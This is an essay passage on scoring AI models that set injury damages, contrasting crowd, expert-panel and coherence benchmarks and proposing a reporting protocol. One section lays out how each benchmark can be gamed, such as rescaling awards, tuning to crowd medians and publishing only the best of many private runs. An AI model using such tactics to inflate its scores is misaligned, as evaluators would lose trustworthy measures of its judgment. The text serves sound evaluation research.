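A tester could score the same models against a crowd, an expert panel and a set of coherence checks, and the three results could easily conflict. In the following invented example, three models set damages for three injuries. The crowd's and the panel's reference answers are the medians of the awards their members set independently.

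| | Mild injury | Moderate injury | Severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | $10,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Experts | $5,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Model A | $10,000 | $110,000 | $380,000 |
| Model B | $6,000 | $55,000 | $620,000 |
| Model C | $20,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The error for one injury is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's answer to the reference answer, ignoring any minus sign. For the moderate injury, Model A's $110,000 is 1.1 times the crowd's $100,000, so its error is 0.10. A's errors for the mild and severe injuries are 0 and 0.05, so its average error is 0.05. Using logarithms keeps the severe injury from dominating the average.

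Each model also takes 12 coherence checks, such as whether it awards more when the pain lasts longer.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the crowd | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Error against the experts | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Failed coherence checks | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each model ranks first on one of the three benchmarks. Model C's answers are twice the crowd's and typically 2.6 times the experts', yet it passes every coherence check. Averaging the ranks would make B the overall winner, since it ranks first on the expert benchmark and second on the other two. But that average doesn't measure distance from any target, and all three models would tie if the tester left out the expert benchmark.

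The difference in coherence between A and C could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally likely to fail a check, all four failures would still come from the same model about 9% of the time.

### Separating level from relative values

Dividing Model C's answers by two reduces its error against the crowd from 0.69 to zero. Its answers therefore differ from the crowd's only in the overall level of awards, not in the order of the injuries or how much worse one is than another.

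The same correction works for any model. Dividing all its answers by the median of its three ratios to the reference gives the lowest error that scaling them all by one number can achieve.

| | Level relative to the crowd | Error left | Level relative to the experts | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| Model C | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.37 |

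Removing level moves C from last place to first against the crowd, and slightly ahead of A against the experts. Multiplying all of C's awards by the same number cannot bring them close to the experts' awards, because the experts award 120 times as much for the severe injury as for the mild one and C awards only 40 times as much.

Scoring only the order of the injuries would be useless here, because every model and both groups rank the three the same way. A real benchmark would need many injuries of similar severity to distinguish good models from one another by order.

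### What each benchmark rewards and how to game it

| Benchmark | What scores well | What it can't detect | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Typical answers | Errors that most people share, and judgment better than theirs | Survey similar people and tune the model to their medians |
| Experts | Answers that follow professional practice | Errors that the experts share | Train on the panel's earlier answers, or mention everything a rubric might list |
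| Coherence | Answers that move the right way and fit together | A wrong level, and any prejudice that the checks don't cover | Replace judgment with a fixed formula |

Level is the easiest thing to game because a single number controls it. Model C's developer could tell the model to halve every award. The model would then go from last to first when scored against the crowd, and still pass the coherence checks, without judging any injury differently.

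Coherence is harder to game, but Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) show in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* how a model can improve its coherence score without improving its judgment. They built a program that asks a model for the probabilities of related events and adjusts those probabilities until they are consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program optimised for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

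A score can lose its meaning even if no developer cheats. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that researchers who keep working to improve on a popular benchmark end up selecting methods that suit that particular benchmark.

Private testing by developers can inflate published scores. If a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise in the scores. Chang and colleagues cite an argument that private testing has skewed LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models, in favour of a few large companies. A benchmark's makers can limit this inflation by recording every attempt.

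### Matching the benchmark to the use

A lawyer who wants to forecast a verdict should prefer a model that predicts verdicts well, which can eventually be checked against real ones. The best test is therefore a set of recent cases that the model hasn't seen, with the lawyers' demands left in because real jurors hear them. Until enough verdicts come in, the judgments of a crowd from the same county are a reasonable substitute.

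An expert panel is the natural choice for scoring how models apply the law, but it should explain what the rule requires instead of voting on the outcome. In *Silicon Formalism*, scoring by the judges' majority vote would have marked GPT-5 wrong for applying a cap that the law required.

An injured person usually needs advice on both whether to accept a settlement offer and whether the offer is fair. Suppose the man with the moderate injury is offered $60,000. If he has a 70% chance of winning $100,000 at trial, and a trial costs him $20,000 win or lose, he can expect $50,000 from going to trial, so the offer is better. If a model forecast a $200,000 award instead, his expected gain would come out at $120,000, and refusing would look better. A benchmark of verdicts can catch that mistake, but a forecast can't establish whether $60,000 is fair. Advice about fairness should at least pass coherence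 checks, because advice that changes with the wording of his question is of little use to him.

A legislature might instead use a model to draft a schedule of awards. Legislators can average away random variation before they publish the schedule, but a level that is 10% too low will shortchange every claimant. The relative values of the awards matter too, and both the public and experts can help judge those. The overall level is a political choice, so closeness to any reference is a poor reason to let a model set it.

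Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found that which system is best can depend on its intended use. They studied models that grade other models' output, and distinguished deciding whether to block each item from estimating what share of items is toxic. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an estimated share but not in decisions about single items. When they tested five commercial models on toxic comments, the grader chosen in the usual way performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen with their approach.

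### When two methods agree

If a model does well against both the crowd and the experts, the agreement counts as confirmation only under certain conditions, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) worked out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test score as reflecting both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods.

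For AI systems, the traits could be judgment about compensation and judgment about punishment, and the methods could be scoring against a crowd and scoring against experts. The tester scores many models on each trait with each method, then calculates how strongly the four sets of scores correlate across models. The values below come from an artificial example by Campbell and Fiske, with the damages equivalents added.

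| What the two scores share | Correlation | Equivalent for damages |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | .89 | Compensation against a crowd, measured twice |
| Trait only | .57 | Compensation against a crowd and against experts |
| Method only | .51 | Compensation and punishment, both against a crowd |
| Neither | .22 | Compensation against a crowd, punishment against experts |

The first correlation measures reliability. The second is evidence of validity if it is well above zero and higher than the fourth. Ideally it should also be higher than the third, because otherwise the scores depend more on the method than on the trait. The traits should also relate to one another in much the same way under every method.

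Real tests often fail. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of the children's honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates seem to have mostly reported a general impression of each child.

Scoring the same models against all three kinds of benchmark also helps when two of the benchmarks share a bias. Suppose news stories about huge verdicts have influenced both the crowd and the experts, so that models that name large sums score well with both groups. If 20% of the variance in each compensation score comes from good judgment about compensation, 40% from this shared bias and 40% from unrelated noise, the two scores correlate at .60. That looks respectable, but two-thirds of the agreement comes from the bias.

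If the same bias also affects punishment, and skill at one kind of judgment is unrelated to skill at the other, then compensation scored by the crowd will correlate at .40 with punishment scored by the experts. Subtracting .40 from .60 leaves .20, the part due to judgment about compensation. Campbell and Fiske call this "relative validity" and think it may be all researchers can hope for in practice.

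The subtraction fails if the bias affects only compensation. If both groups undervalue pain that leaves no visible scar, models that do the same will score well on compensation with both groups but gain no advantage on punishment. That shared mistake would then look like valid judgment in the matrix. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), which models errors that AI graders share with the references used to check them, notes a related problem from research on medical tests. Without a trusted standard, the data may provide little information about how far errors are shared, and the estimate then depends on its assumptions.

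*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example from AI. The models answered questions about their own behaviour, and people and three other models rated samples of that behaviour. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the model ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the self-descriptions only against the model ratings would have thought them fairly accurate. If one common cause explained all the agreement, the correlation with the human ratings should have been at least about .3. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive because, with only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance.

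Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the approach on a much larger scale, to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by answer format and by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. Two benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (.275 against .138). Ethics benchmarks agreed more with tests of general capability than with one another.

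The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

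Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that don't correlate. Campbell and Fiske likewise give three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. The third explanation seems quite likely for fair compensation. Models A and B may score highest on different benchmarks because the public's sense of fairness differs from the courts' practice. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one benchmark that measures fairness properly. Three models are far too few to settle this. Even with 25 models, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .13 to .75.

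### Trying a method on known answers first

Another way to test a scoring method is to use it on questions that have known answers. The tester hides the answers, ranks the models by the method, and compares that ranking with a ranking by true accuracy. If the two match, there is some reason to trust the method where no answers exist. EigenBench ran this test with science questions.

Paleka and colleagues did the same for coherence, using forecasts of events that happened after the models were trained and whose outcomes were already known. They measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For instance, if a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, someone who bets against both is sure to make money. On average, models with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate, but the strength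 of the link varied a lot between checks. Some, such as those on conditional probabilities, correlated with accuracy at above .9, while others correlated with it only weakly.

That is good evidence about forecasting but weaker evidence about fair compensation, partly because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Almost any two sensible scores will therefore correlate across a group that ranges from weak models to strong ones, so a coherence score could predict accuracy only because both reflect general ability. Testers can test for this by checking whether the correlation holds among models of about the same ability.

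The other reason is that the two kinds of question may be too different for one scoring method to work on both. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses training AI agents on tasks that people can check, in the hope that they will also do well on vaguer tasks that people can't. For that to work, success on the first must reliably indicate success on the second, even when the agent moves to new work. The same condition applies to scoring methods. A method that works for a man's lost wages, where careful answers agree because they are based on payslips, may measure only convention when the question is about his pain.

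A tester can avoid part of this problem by planting a known fault. The tester could instruct a copy of Model A to award 20% less whenever the injured person has worked in a low-paid job, and see which benchmarks score the copy lower. The tester knows that the copy is worse without knowing the right award for anyone. A crowd benchmark might score the copy higher if Model A's awards were slightly too high, but a responsiveness test that varied the person's job should detect the fault. This method shows whether a benchmark can detect a given fault, but only if someone has thought to plant it.

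### A protocol for reporting results

A single score hides most of what a reader needs in order to judge a claim about accuracy. A report on a model such as C should include at least five things:

1. **The target.** "Fairness" is too vague. "The median award from adults eligible for jury service in this county, who have read the file without a lawyer's demand" is a target that other people can measure or reject.
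2. **Order and level, separately.** For Model C, the report would say that its awards are twice the crowd's and otherwise in the same proportions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, similarly argues that agreement on rank is not enough, because a grader's severity and stability also matter.
3. **Variation between repeats.** The tester should ask each question many times in fresh conversations and give the spread, and repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.
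4. **The effect of an anchor.** The tester should give the anchoring measure for a lawyer's demand, along with the awards that C makes without one.
5. **Disagreement among the people behind the reference.** A median of $100,000 means one thing if half the crowd awarded between $80,000 and $120,000, and another if half awarded between $20,000 and $500,000.

How testers ask people for judgments can hide or create disagreement. Suppose 100 people say whether a $300,000 offer is fair. Forty think it clearly is, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 find both answers reasonable. If everyone must pick one answer and the last 30 say yes, the offer is judged fair by 70 votes to 30. If they say no, it is judged unfair by 60 to 40, although nobody's opinion has changed. Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare forced choices with a format in which people select every answer they find reasonable.

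Two recent papers on AI evaluation support most of this protocol. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from political science. In the damages example, the broad idea is fair compensation, the explicit definition is the target in the first item of the list, the instrument is the survey with its scoring rule, and the measurement is a number such as 0.05. They think AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. Writing down the definition lets injured people, insurers and judges object to it without understanding the scoring. It also separates their objections from complaints that the survey was badly run.

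Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In an eight-part checklist, they recommend giving a precise definition, reporting uncertainty for every main score, and using measures that preserve real differences between people's judgments. These recommendations match the first, third and fifth items.

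The checklist also covers matters the five items miss. One is how the testers chose the cases. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. For damages, that could mean published appeals, where the injuries are not typical. Another is contamination, since the cases and their awards may have been in a model's training data. A third is error analysis, which would show, for instance, whether Model A's failed checks all involve the same kind of injury.

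Wallach and colleagues add that testers should consider the consequences of measuring at all and re-examine a benchmark's validity for each new use. If insurers and injured people both consult models tuned to a crowd's medians, settlements will probably drift towards those medians. A later survey might then find that people and models agree more closely, partly because the models had influenced what people regard as a normal award.
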